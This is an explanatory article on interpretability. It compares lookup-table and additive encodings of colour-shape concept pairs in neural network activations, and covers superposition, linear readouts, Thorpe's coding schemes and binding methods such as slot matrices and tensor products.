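# Lookup-Table and Compositional Encoding of Concept Pairs in Neural Networks

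## How a network can hold two concepts in one vector

A neural network can represent a combination of concepts, such as an object's colour and shape, with a lookup-table code or a compositional code. In a lookup-table code, every combination has its own vector (a list of numbers), and knowing the vectors for other combinations does not help predict the vector for "red square". In a compositional code, each concept, such as "red" or "square", has one vector, and the network builds every combination from these vectors using a single rule. The difference matters most in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network represent.

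### Activations, features and readouts

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a layer of two neurons receives the numbers 1 and 2. The first neuron has weights 3 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, so its total is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The second has weights −1 and 0 and no bias, so its total is −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The layer's output, (1.5, 0), is its *activation vector* for this input. Real activation vectors are much longer. According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), the vectors that language models produce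 from text usually have thousands of entries, and the models have many more concepts than that to represent.

A *feature* is a property of the input that might show up in the vector's numbers, such as the object being red or the text mentioning cats. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of much of the current vocabulary, and did not firmly commit to any. A broad definition is enough here. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input, whether or not any model uses it.

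The central idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Let "red" have the direction (1, 0) and "square" the direction (1, 1). An input with red at strength 2 and square at strength 3 then produces

2 · (1, 0) + 3 · (1, 1) = (5, 3).

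Two concepts now share one vector, and there is no "red neuron" to point at, since the 5 in first place mixes both.

A *linear readout* recovers a concept by taking a weighted sum of the activations and comparing it with a threshold. The weights (1, −1) give 5 − 3 = 2, the strength of red, and the weights (0, 1) give 3, the strength of square. A threshold of 1 would turn either number into a yes or a no. The weights that recover red differ from the direction that represents red, which is (1, 0). Using (1, 0) as the readout would give 5, because it adds the strength of square to the strength of red. Garg and colleagues use "cat" and "happy" to make the same point, that the directions of two features may overlap as long as the readout for each is orthogonal (at a right angle) to the direction of the other. They use the term interference for any overlap that remains between a readout and another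 feature's direction.

Linear readouts get so much attention because a neuron also starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. A neuron can therefore respond in a single step to any feature that a linear readout can extract from the previous layer. Researchers also fit their own linear readouts, called linear probes, to recorded activations.

### More features than dimensions

Two neurons can represent two features with exact readouts, but adding a third introduces some error. *Superposition* means allowing such error to store more features than there are dimensions, by giving the features nearly orthogonal directions.

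Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let each direction serve as its own readout. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readouts give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero picks out the right one. If the first two are active together, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts give about 0.5, 0.5 and −1. That is still correct, at half strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is gone. (A plane is a cramped place for this, and 120 degrees is far from a right angle. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for enormous numbers of directions that really are close to orthogonal.)

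Superposition works when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it stored more of them, even though they overlapped. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far results from such small networks generalise.

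Garg and colleagues have since calculated how many features a given number of neurons can hold. Suppose that no input activates more than *k* out of *m* features. If every readout overlaps every other feature's direction by less than ε/*k*, the total error from *k* active features stays below ε. With two active features and a tolerated error of 0.2, each overlap has to stay under 0.1. A number of neurons proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to keep the overlaps this small, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They also prove that linear readouts cannot work with many fewer neurons. Nonlinear decoding needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) neurons, and the difference between the two methods grows with the number of concepts that occur together.

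### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* extends the two-feature sum to everything a layer represents. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as *x* = Σ *aᵢvᵢ*, where *vᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* and *aᵢ* its strength. When few features are active and the directions are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of *x* with *vᵢ* (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is approximately *aᵢ*.

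*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as some language models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it. The survey therefore proposes stating the hypothesis for one named model, layer, feature and dataset at a time.

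The choice of feature can greatly change the result. In one case from the survey, Nanda and colleagues (2023) fitted linear probes to a network trained on game records from the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

This is why the hypothesis doesn't settle how a network encodes concept pairs. If "red square" counts as one feature with its own direction, a network with a separate direction for every coloured shape satisfies the hypothesis. So does a network with one set of directions for colours and another for shapes.

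### Sixteen vectors or eight

Take inputs that each show a single object in one of 4 colours and one of 4 shapes. The *pair vector* v_ij is the activation vector that the network produces when colour *i* occurs with shape *j*. There are 16 of them:

| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | v₁₁ | v₁₂ | v₁₃ | v₁₄ |
| **green** | v₂₁ | v₂₂ | v₂₃ | v₂₄ |
| **blue** | v₃₁ | v₃₂ | v₃₃ | v₃₄ |
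| **yellow** | v₄₁ | v₄₂ | v₄₃ | v₄₄ |

These 16 vectors may be unrelated, or the network may build them from 8 reusable *component vectors*, four for the colours and four for the shapes. In the second case, the component vector for "red" would be part of every vector in the first row.

Encoding two concepts separately is better when they sometimes appear apart. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This one word is enough until a tree appears alone. The speaker then needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part of the first, and would have done better with "tree" and "sidewalk". If two concepts always appear together in the data, a single word is more efficient, and nothing in the data could show that it has two parts.

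### Two things that "lookup table" can mean

The phrase "lookup table" causes confusion because it can describe either how the pair vectors are arranged relative to one another or how the network computes them.

Language models routinely produce vectors by lookup. They first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then retrieve a stored vector for each one, with no calculation. PyTorch's *Embedding*, the documentation page for the component that does this in a widely used software library, describes it as "a simple lookup table". The page's example stores ten vectors of three numbers each. Entry 4 occurs twice in the input, and both times the output is (1.4970, 1.3448, −0.9685).

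None of this restricts what the stored numbers are. Suppose a table holds four of the grid's pair vectors:

- red square (1, 3) and blue square (4, 3)
- red circle (1, 7) and blue circle (4, 7)

The network stores and fetches each entry separately, as a lookup table does. But the entries are arranged compositionally, because the step from red to blue is (3, 0) for both squares and circles. Three of the entries are therefore enough to predict the fourth.

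Trained language models contain something close to compositional encoding, even though their vocabularies usually have separate entries for "walk", "walked" and "Walk". In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) took word pairs with the same relation, such as "walk" and "walked", and averaged the difference between the two stored vectors across all the pairs. They added this average to the base word's vector, put the sum into the model in place of the stored entry, and prompted the model to name the word it stood for. Llama 3 8B named the intended word for 92% of plurals, 80% of capitalised forms and 71% of past tenses. It did so for only 8% of words in "-er", such as "walker", but that test included just 12 words.

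These averages included the very words being tested, which slightly inflates the results. For plurals that have no vocabulary entry of their own, and so could not have contributed to the averages, the figure fell to 30%, or 56% if we include words that the model recovered within its first ten layers. The regularity is strong for common inflections and weak elsewhere, but still strong enough for the model to use. The published version of *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2026) reports that deleting inflected entries and having the model build those words by addition frees 10 to 40% of vocabulary slots with minimal effect on performance. The model then produces those words by composition instead of lookup.

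The opposite mismatch is also possible. A layer could have 16 neurons, one per pair, each taking an input of 1 from its colour and 1 from its shape, with a bias of −1.5. Only the neuron that receives both inputs ends above zero, at 0.5. This network calculates its pair vectors from eight reusable signals, but the 16 vectors are mutually orthogonal, so a red square is no closer to a red circle than to a blue star.

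A network can memorise material and still give related items related vectors, so memorisation alone does not show that the vectors are unrelated. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorise which points of a large graph are neighbours. The networks could have used arbitrary vectors for the points and stored the neighbour relations in a weight matrix. Instead, they arranged the vectors by position in the whole graph, so that the vectors reflected distances between points that had never appeared together in training. This happened even where the arrangement was no more compact than a list, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. Their evidence comes from symbolic tasks.

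### What depends on the answer

The number of parts to understand grows with the sum of the concept counts for component vectors, and with their product for whole-pair vectors. For the grid, the difference between 8 and 16 hardly matters, but for 100 colours and 100 shapes it is 200 against 10,000. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use a sentence template with 77 possible subjects, 5 verbs and 77 objects. Those 159 parts combine into 29,645 sentences, which are still a very small fragment of English. Olah (2023) writes in *Distributed Representations* that being able to understand a network through its parts, without going through the combinations, seems critical to understanding it at all.

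The choice of code also affects whether a finding on some pairs holds for the rest. Olah considers a code with one neuron per coloured shape, an example he takes from Thorpe (1989), and points out that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on it. On the grid, the probe needs only a weight of 1 on each of the four red neurons and 0 on the other twelve. In Olah's view, such a network still has no "red" feature. If the probe's training data contains no red stars, the red-star neuron is silent throughout, so a fit that starts from zero weights leaves its weight at zero, and the probe misses red stars.

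Edits fail in the same way. In the one-neuron-per-pair code, turning a red square blue means lowering the red-square neuron by its full activation and raising the blue-square neuron by the same amount. Applying the same change to a red circle gives a vector that matches no object. By contrast, in the four-entry table above, the red-to-blue step measured on squares, (3, 0), moves the red circle at (1, 7) exactly to the blue circle at (4, 7).

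Even with a compositional arrangement, an edit may not work. Lee and colleagues stress that a probe shows only that a layer contains information, not that the network uses it to produce its output. Wattenberg and Viégas describe how a network could hold the same concept along two directions, one for the current word and one for the previous word, so that the best vector for predicting behaviour is a poor one for changing it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can drift between layers or languages. An edit that carries over from squares to circles in one layer may therefore fail in the next.

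## One vector per pair compared with a sum of two vectors

A lookup-table code puts no condition on the pair vectors. For each colour *i* and shape *j*, v_ij can be any vector at all. An additive code, the simplest compositional code, requires that

v_ij = μ + a_i + b_j

for every pair, where μ is the average of all the pair vectors, a_i is the component vector for colour *i*, and b_j is the one for shape *j*.

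The small table of red and blue squares and circles satisfies this formula. Its average μ is (2.5, 5), and the component vectors are (−1.5, 0) for red, (1.5, 0) for blue, (0, −2) for square and (0, 2) for circle. Adding μ, red and square gives (1, 3), which is the stored entry for red square, and the same method gives the other three entries. But if we change blue circle from (4, 7) to (4, 8), no choice of component vectors will reproduce all four entries.

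Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call pair vectors that fit such a sum "decomposable". They show that pair vectors are decomposable exactly when the difference between any two of them does not depend on a component they share. Red square minus blue square must therefore equal red circle minus blue circle, or, rearranged,

red square + blue circle = red circle + blue square.

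In every rectangle in the grid, the two pairs of opposite corners likewise have equal sums. The seven vectors in the red row and the square column are therefore enough to predict all 16. For example, yellow star must equal yellow square + red star − red square.

The pair vectors don't determine the component vectors uniquely. Adding (10, 0) to both colour vectors and subtracting it from both shape vectors leaves every pair vector the same. Trager and colleagues get a unique solution by requiring the colour vectors to sum to zero and the shape vectors to sum to zero. The vector for "red" then describes red relative to the other colours in the grid, so removing yellow from the grid changes the red vector even though the network stays the same. The red vector is also not the activation that the word "red" would produce alone. In an example from Trager and colleagues, phrases combine "blue",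 "red" and "green" with "bike" and "house", and the separate meaning of "green house" affects the average for "green".

### Thorpe's four codes

Thorpe (1989) described four ways in which neurons that are either on or off could represent coloured shapes. On the grid, they work as follows:

- The *local* code has 16 neurons, one per pair, and one is on at a time.
- The *semi-local* code has 8 neurons, one per colour and one per shape. A red square turns on two of them.
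- The *semi-distributed* code makes concepts share neurons. In the example that Olah discusses, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Six neurons can cover the grid this way. For instance, red could be A alone, green A and B, blue B and C, and yellow A and C, with the same scheme for shapes on D, E and F.
- The *highly distributed* or *dense* code has 4 neurons. These have 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns, one for each pair.

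Olah argues that these encodings differ in two independent ways, rather than lying on one scale from local to distributed. One is composition, meaning whether the features are whole pairs or separate colours and shapes. The other is superposition, meaning whether the features share neurons.

| | No shared neurons | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs are the features** | local, 16 neurons | highly distributed, 4 neurons |
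| **Colours and shapes are the features** | semi-local, 8 neurons | semi-distributed, 6 neurons |

Olah presents this as an informal note and does not claim that it is new. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary on neural coding, had already objected that the terms "local" and "distributed" were open to misinterpretation and described neural codes poorly.

Both codes in the top row of the table are lookup tables, but the dense code has no "red square neuron", so failing to find one does not rule out a lookup table.

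The number of neurons doesn't determine whether a code is additive, because a four-neuron code can be either additive or a lookup table. For example, the first two neurons can encode the colour (red 00, green 01, blue 10, yellow 11) and the last two can encode the shape in the same way. Every pair vector is then a colour part plus a shape part. Randomly reassigning the same 16 patterns to the pairs almost always produces a lookup table. Olah treats the dense code as a code for whole pairs, which is right for an arbitrary assignment of patterns but not for this one.

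### Counting dimensions

Subtract the average μ from all 16 pair vectors. The centred vectors sum to zero, so the last one follows from the other 15, and together they span at most 15 dimensions. In an additive code, the four colour vectors sum to zero and span at most three dimensions. The shape vectors span at most three more, which makes six. For *m* colours and *n* shapes, the limits are

- *mn* − 1 for a lookup table,
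- *m* + *n* − 2 for an additive code.

With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 9,999 against 198. (Trager and colleagues give a limit one higher for the additive code, because they count before subtracting the average.)

The difference between 15 and 6 is 9, or (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1). These nine dimensions can represent whatever is specific to a pair, such as a property of red squares that follows from neither red nor square. They contain the interaction residual, which is what remains of a pair vector after subtracting the best additive fit.

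Both numbers are upper limits, so the count can rule out only the additive code. If the centred pair vectors span more than six dimensions, the code is not exactly additive, but if they span six or fewer, it could be either, since even a shuffled dense code never spans more than four. Trager and colleagues point out that vectors chosen without special structure will not be decomposable, because an additive code occupies so few dimensions. Measured activations also contain noise, which can fill the remaining dimensions of an otherwise additive code. A usable test therefore has to measure how well an additive code fits the vectors.

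The count also explains why the six-neuron code loses no information compared with the eight-neuron one. Exactly one colour neuron is on at any time, so any three determine the fourth. The same is true of the shape neurons, so the eight neurons use only six dimensions.

### What a linear readout can select

A linear readout can pick out a single pair from either code. In the eight-neuron code, the readout can give the red neuron and the square neuron a weight of 1 each and all other neurons a weight of 0. A red square then scores 2, any other red object or any other square scores 1, and everything else scores 0. A threshold of 1.5 selects only red squares, while a threshold of 0.5 selects everything that is red or square. A linear readout can produce the same scores from any additive code that uses all six of its dimensions.

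Olah's harder example is a neuron that responds to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. It can be built from a code with one neuron per pair by putting a weight of 1 on each of the neurons for the two wanted pairs, but it can't be built from an additive code.

To see why, let *w* be the readout's weights. The score of a pair is the inner product of *w* with its vector, which splits into three terms:

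*w*·v_ij = *w*·μ + *w*·a_i + *w*·b_j

The scores of black circle and white triangle add up to 2*w*·μ plus one term each for black, white, circle and triangle. The scores of black triangle and white circle contain the same terms, so they add up to the same total. For the readout to respond only to black circle and white triangle, both of their scores must exceed the threshold *t*, which puts their total above 2*t*. The other two scores must each be at most *t*, which puts their total at or below 2*t*. Because the two totals are equal, the readout can't meet both conditions.

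The proof doesn't depend on the number of neurons or on how the network learned its weights, so a wider layer or more training won't help as long as the code stays additive.

The argument extends to any set of pairs. For each colour, the readout responds to the shapes whose term *w*·b_j lies above some cutoff, and the colour only moves the cutoff up or down. Lowering the cutoff adds shapes without removing any, so for any two colours, one list of shapes must contain the other. For example, the lists can be "square and circle" for red and "square" for blue, but they can't be "circle" for black and "triangle" for white. Conversely, if an additive code uses all six dimensions, every set of pairs that meets this condition has a readout.

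There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of pairs in the grid, counting the empty set and the full one. Here is how many of them a single linear readout can select:

| Code | Neurons | Selectable sets |
|---|---|---|
| local | 16 | 65,536 |
| semi-local | 8 | 6,902 |
| semi-distributed, as above | 6 | 6,902 |
| highly distributed | 4 | 1,882 |

The last row shows that the local code's flexibility comes from its 15 dimensions. A lookup table that fits into four neurons is less flexible than an additive code with six. It may not even allow a readout for "red", as Olah notes. Suppose the patterns are 0000 for red square, 1111 for red circle, 0101 for blue star and 1010 for green triangle. The two red patterns have the same sum as the other two, so by the same diagonal argument, no linear readout can separate red from the rest.

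Olah also writes that only the local code can select black circles and white triangles, which is slightly too strong a claim for dense codes. If black circle happens to be 1111 and white triangle 1110, a readout that requires the first three neurons to be on selects exactly those two. But the network would need a lucky assignment of patterns for each such selection.

### What the limit means for later layers and for probabilities

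A network with an additive code can still respond only to black circles and white triangles, in two steps. First, one neuron in the next layer responds only to black circles and another only to white triangles, which in effect creates a lookup-table entry for each pair. A later neuron then adds their outputs.

This works for pairs that occur in training, but it may not carry over to new ones. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization* (2024) analyses models that pass an input made of components through a fixed transformation, such as a very wide network with random weights, and train only a linear readout. These models can fit any training set, but on new inputs they can only add up values for the combinations of components that they saw in training. For a pair that never occurred, the only parts seen before are the colour and the shape, so the output is again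 a colour value plus a shape value. A model trained on black circles, black triangles and white circles has no separate value for white triangles, so it cannot treat them as an exception. The result leaves open what happens when training also changes the inner layers.

The diagonal rule also has a consequence for probabilities. Trager and colleagues study vision-language models such as CLIP, which match images with captions. The inner product of a caption vector and an image vector gives the logarithm of their joint probability, up to a constant. Sums of vectors therefore become products of probabilities. If the image vectors span the whole space, the caption vectors are additive exactly when the model treats colour and shape as independent given the image. For any one image, this means

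P(black circle) · P(white triangle) = P(black triangle) · P(white circle).

A model whose caption vectors are exact sums of component vectors cannot express the judgement that an image shows either a black circle or a white triangle, but neither a black triangle nor a white circle. However, it can score an image against 8 component vectors instead of 16 captions.

### Why a "red" probe succeeds on a table

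In a lookup table that uses all 15 dimensions, a linear readout can give each pair any score, so a probe can pick out any set of pairs, including all 1,820 sets of four in the grid. A probe for "red square, green circle, blue triangle or yellow star" works as well as a probe for the four red pairs, although the four have nothing in common. In an additive code, a probe can select at most 332 of the 1,820 sets, including the four red pairs but not the mixed set. We should therefore expect a probe for red to succeed with both codes.

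Averaging activations can mislead in the same way. In the local code, subtracting the average of all 16 pair vectors, μ, from the average of the four red ones gives a vector with 3/16 on each of the four red neurons and −1/16 on each of the other twelve. This looks like a component vector for red, and using it as a readout separates red objects from all others. But such averages can be computed for any table, whether or not the network builds anything from them. Here, adding them does not reproduce the pair vectors. The sum of μ, the "red" vector and the corresponding "square" vector is only 7/16 on the red-square neuron, where it should be 1, and 3/16 on each of the six neurons for other red objects and other squares, where it should be 0.

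Garg and colleagues call features *linearly represented* if the activation vector is built from their directions, and *linearly accessible* if a linear readout recovers them. In the local code, red is accessible, but only the 16 pairs are represented. Olah's conclusion that the code has no "red" feature would still hold if a later neuron used this readout to respond to everything red. That response would be a property of the later neuron, and the layer itself would still contain 16 separate vectors.

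### How composition and superposition compete

Olah argues that even if composition and superposition are independent choices, more of one leaves less room for the other, because both use up the same supply of activation patterns.

A layer of *d* on-off neurons has 2^*d* patterns. If it has to represent *F* features that can occur in any combination, each of the 2^*F* combinations needs its own pattern, so *F* can be at most *d*. Four neurons can hold four such features. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, each feature needs just one pattern, so four neurons can hold 16, though reading them out may require a nonlinear step. Olah describes volume as growing exponentially with the number of bits available, with unrestricted composition using all of it for combinations and maximal superposition using it for separate items.

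The grid lies between these extremes. If its eight concepts could occur in any combination, the layer would need eight neurons to represent all 2⁸ = 256 combinations. But an object has one colour and one shape, so only 16 combinations occur. The network doesn't need patterns for the other 240, which Olah calls "holes", and can use those patterns for other things. This makes possible the orderly four-neuron code, which composes colours with shapes and also packs eight concepts into four neurons.

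Elhage and colleagues analyse the smallest case, in which two features must fit into one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can represent the first as 1 and the second as −1 and filter the output with a ReLU. The second option preserves each feature when it occurs alone, but if both occur, their values cancel to 0, which represents neither.

A simplified calculation shows when sharing produces less error than dropping the second feature. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and that the network has no bias and is scored by squared error. Dropping the second feature gives an error of 1 whenever it is present, so the average error is *p*. Sharing gives an error of 2 when both are present, so the average error is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 for sharing and 0.1 for dropping. Above *p*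 = 0.5, dropping produces less error. Elhage and colleagues used features of varying strength and let the network learn a bias. They also found an abrupt switch between the two arrangements, at a point that depends on how often the features occur and how important each one is.

For the grid, this means that red and green can share a dimension without ambiguity, because a single object never has both colours. Red and square can't share one, because if red counted as 1 and square as −1, a red square would come out as 0, the same as a blue circle. Thorpe's semi-distributed code follows this pattern, with colours overlapping colours and shapes overlapping shapes. This way of saving dimensions works only with one object at a time. With several in view, red and green can occur together, and the network must also track which colour belongs to which shape.

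The neuron counts from Garg and colleagues allow a rough comparison for larger grids. A lookup table for 100 colours and 100 shapes has *F* = 10,000 features with *k* = 1 active, while an additive code has *F* = 200 with *k* = 2. For nonlinear decoding, *k* log(*F*/*k*) is about 9.2 in both cases, because both codes have to distinguish the same 10,000 objects. For linear readouts, the upper limit *k*² log *F* is about 9.2 for the table and 21 for the sum. These formulas leave out constant factors, and they allow any two features to occur together, including two colours, so the additive code may need fewer neurons than they suggest. Even so, superposition can fit a table of 10,000 entries into far fewer than 9,999 dimensions, which undercuts the idea that networks must compose because a lookup table takes too much space.

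The packed table makes anything broader than a pair harder to read out. The readout for each pair has a small error from overlaps with the others. The obvious readout for "red" sums 100 of these readouts, so their errors can accumulate. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a nonlinear activation function does not significantly increase the number of features that such readouts can handle, so an ordinary neuron in the next layer has much the same limit as a linear probe.

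Peng and colleagues instead compare codes by the number of vectors in the dictionary and the number needed to describe one input. For the 4×4 grid, a dictionary of whole pairs has 16 vectors and uses one per input, while a dictionary of components has 8 and uses two. (These counts exclude the average μ.) More generally, they prove that if the features of a dictionary occur in all combinations and with sufficiently varied strengths, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many vectors on some inputs. Halving the dictionary for the 4×4 grid exactly doubles the number of vectors used per input. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the same doubling shrinks the dictionary from 10,000 vectors to 200.

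Whole-pair vectors have a further disadvantage when the two concepts vary in strength independently. Suppose the vector for "red square" is the sum of the "red" and "square" vectors at equal strength. Scaling it changes both strengths by the same factor, so no multiple of it matches an input with red at strength 3 and square at strength 1. A dictionary of whole pairs would need another entry for that input, while the two component vectors can represent every mixture of red and square.

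## Binding: recording which concept goes with which

An additive code works for one object at a time, but not for two. Suppose a network represents a scene by adding the pair vectors of the objects in it. For a red circle and a blue square, the total is

(μ + red + circle) + (μ + blue + square).

A scene with a red square and a blue circle and a scene with a red circle and a blue square have the same six terms in their sums, in a different order. Both scenes therefore get the same vector, and no later layer can distinguish them. Better component vectors won't help, because in every additive code the two pairs of opposite corners of a rectangle in the grid have equal sums.

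Adding vectors also loses word order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum when the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" are added. The expressions 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would also have the same sum as each other. Cognitive scientists call the task of recording what belongs with what the *binding problem*, usually when discussing the brain.

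Adding whole-pair vectors avoids this confusion if each pair has its own neuron. A red circle and a blue square then turn on two neurons, and a red square and a blue circle turn on two others. If the table is packed into fewer neurons, different sets of pairs can have the same sum. In the four-neuron example from the previous section, red square (0000) and red circle (1111) have the same sum as blue star (0101) and green triangle (1010).

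Each pair vector is the sum of its best additive fit and its interaction residual. If we subtract one scene's vector from the other's, μ and all the colour and shape vectors cancel, leaving only residuals. A network that represents a scene by summing its objects' pair vectors can therefore record binding only in the nine dimensions that an additive code for the grid leaves empty. The entries in those dimensions are arbitrary in a lookup table but follow a rule in a binding code.

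Wattenberg and Viégas sort most of the proposed rules into three families, based on matrices, tensor products and references between tokens. In one reference scheme, two tokens count as bound if a particular matrix maps both their vectors to nearly the same "ID". The IDs can be effectively random. Matrices and tensor products put both concepts into one vector, but this scheme leaves them in separate vectors, so there is no pair vector to classify.

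### Slot matrices

To represent an ordered pair (*x*, *y*), take two fixed matrices A and B and store

*r* = A*x* + B*y*.

Each matrix acts as a slot. Let "cats" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "dogs" be (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A, the subject slot, leave vectors unchanged, and let B, the object slot, swap the first two entries with the last two. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, we get

- cats chase dogs: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)
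- dogs chase cats: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The inner product of *r* with A·cats = (1, 0, 0, 0) shows whether cats are the subject. It is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. The inner product of *r* with B·cats = (0, 0, 1, 0) likewise shows whether cats are the object.

The two slots in this example use separate entries, but they could share the same ones. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) in a space of many dimensions, the directions for all words in both slots are still nearly orthogonal. Readback is then approximate, with more error than before, because the same space holds twice as many features.

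Two dimensions are too few for this simple readback. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), keep A the same, and let B rotate vectors by 45 degrees. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (0.29, 0.71). Reading the subject slot gives 0.29 for cats and 0.71 for dogs, which wrongly identifies dogs as the subject. A different readout can recover the subject, because the second entry is 0.71 when cats are the subject and 1.71 when dogs are.

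Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have something resembling slot matrices in their attention layers. To copy information between tokens, an attention layer multiplies the other tokens' vectors by matrices and adds the results to the current token's vector. Wattenberg and Viégas call the analogy suggestive but not exact. Attention matrices discard most dimensions, different matrices are not guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal, and the model also applies nonlinear steps.

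Slots can also be nested. A phrase with parts *c*₁ and *c*₂ can have the vector M₁*c*₁ + M₂*c*₂, and each part can itself be a phrase built in the same way. If both parts are two-word phrases, the second word of the first phrase is multiplied by M₁M₂, and the first word of the second phrase by M₂M₁. These products generally differ, so the vector records each word's place in the whole tree.

Slots can distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a blue circle and a red square if each object has its own slot, as in A(red + circle) + B(blue + square). With one slot for colours and another for shapes, both scenes give the same sum, A·red + B·circle + A·blue + B·square. The drawback of using one slot per object is that swapping the objects between slots changes the vector, even though the scene is the same.

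Slot matrices bind each word to its slot, but the encoding still adds the two slots together. McCoy and colleagues note that in letter sequences, replacing the first letter changes the vector by the same amount whatever follows it. The diagonal argument from the previous section therefore applies. In the four-entry example, the vectors for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do those for "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs". No linear readout can respond to only the first two sentences, so none can detect that the subject and object differ.

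### Echo features

The activations contain one direction per word for each slot, so *m* words and two slots, subject and object, give 2*m* directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicate directions for a word *echo features*. A·cats and B·cats are nearly orthogonal, so a method that learns a dictionary of directions from the activations is likely to list them as two unrelated entries.

Echoes can also make the best vector for predicting behaviour a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical case in which toxic content has one direction for the current token and another for the previous token. They suggest that the best edit would probably subtract both directions, in different amounts.

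A dictionary of echoes looks much like a lookup table because it has separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" and doesn't show that they are related. But if a single matrix turns every subject entry into the corresponding object entry, the network has a rule. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore propose searching for one linear transformation that pairs up a sufficiently large number of echoes.

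The number of pairs needed as evidence of a rule depends on the number of dimensions. For any 500 linearly independent vectors (none of them a weighted sum of the others) in a 500-dimensional layer, and any 500 targets, some matrix maps each vector to its target. So a matrix that pairs up 50 features in that layer is no evidence of a rule. If the first 500 vectors are independent, the 501st pair is the first that could fail to fit.

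### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of *fillers*, each of which occupies a *role*. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject. For a coloured shape, the colour can be the filler and "colour of the circle" or "colour of the square" the role. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector *f* by every entry of the role's vector *r* binds the two. The resulting grid of numbers is their *tensor product*, *f* ⊗ *r*. The sum of the grids for all bindings represents the whole structure.

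Let red be (1, 2) and blue (3, 1), and let the roles be (1, 0) for the circle and (1, 1) for the square. With one row for each entry of the colour vector, and a semicolon between rows:

- red circle and blue square: [1 0; 2 0] + [3 3; 1 1] = [4 3; 3 1]
- red square and blue circle: [1 1; 2 2] + [3 0; 1 0] = [4 1; 3 2]

The two scenes now have different representations, and swapping the order in which we list the objects changes neither.

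*Unbinding* recovers a filler from its role. For the circle, we need a vector whose inner product is 1 with the circle role and 0 with the square role. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions. Its inner products with the rows of the first scene are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the circle's colour is (1, 2), or red. For the second scene, the same calculation gives (3, 1), or blue. If the role vectors are linearly independent, such vectors always exist and unbinding is exact.

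A shortcut is to use the role vector itself. With orthogonal roles, this returns the right filler up to a scale factor. Here the roles overlap, so applying (1, 0) to the first scene gives (4, 3), which is red and blue in equal parts. Smolensky calculated how fast such errors accumulate for random role vectors of length 1 with *N* entries. The expected overlap between two roles shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. By his formula, at *N* = 1,000, the expected total error is as large as the correct filler after about 40 bindings. He considers this estimate very conservative because it ignores cancellation between positive and negative errors.

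A real layer has no reason to display its activations as a tidy grid. McCoy and colleagues therefore flatten the grid into one list, here (4, 3, 3, 1), multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant vector *b*:

W(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*.

The matrix can stretch, rotate or shrink the representation. If the matrix loses no information, a linear readout can undo the change, so the fillers remain just as accessible.

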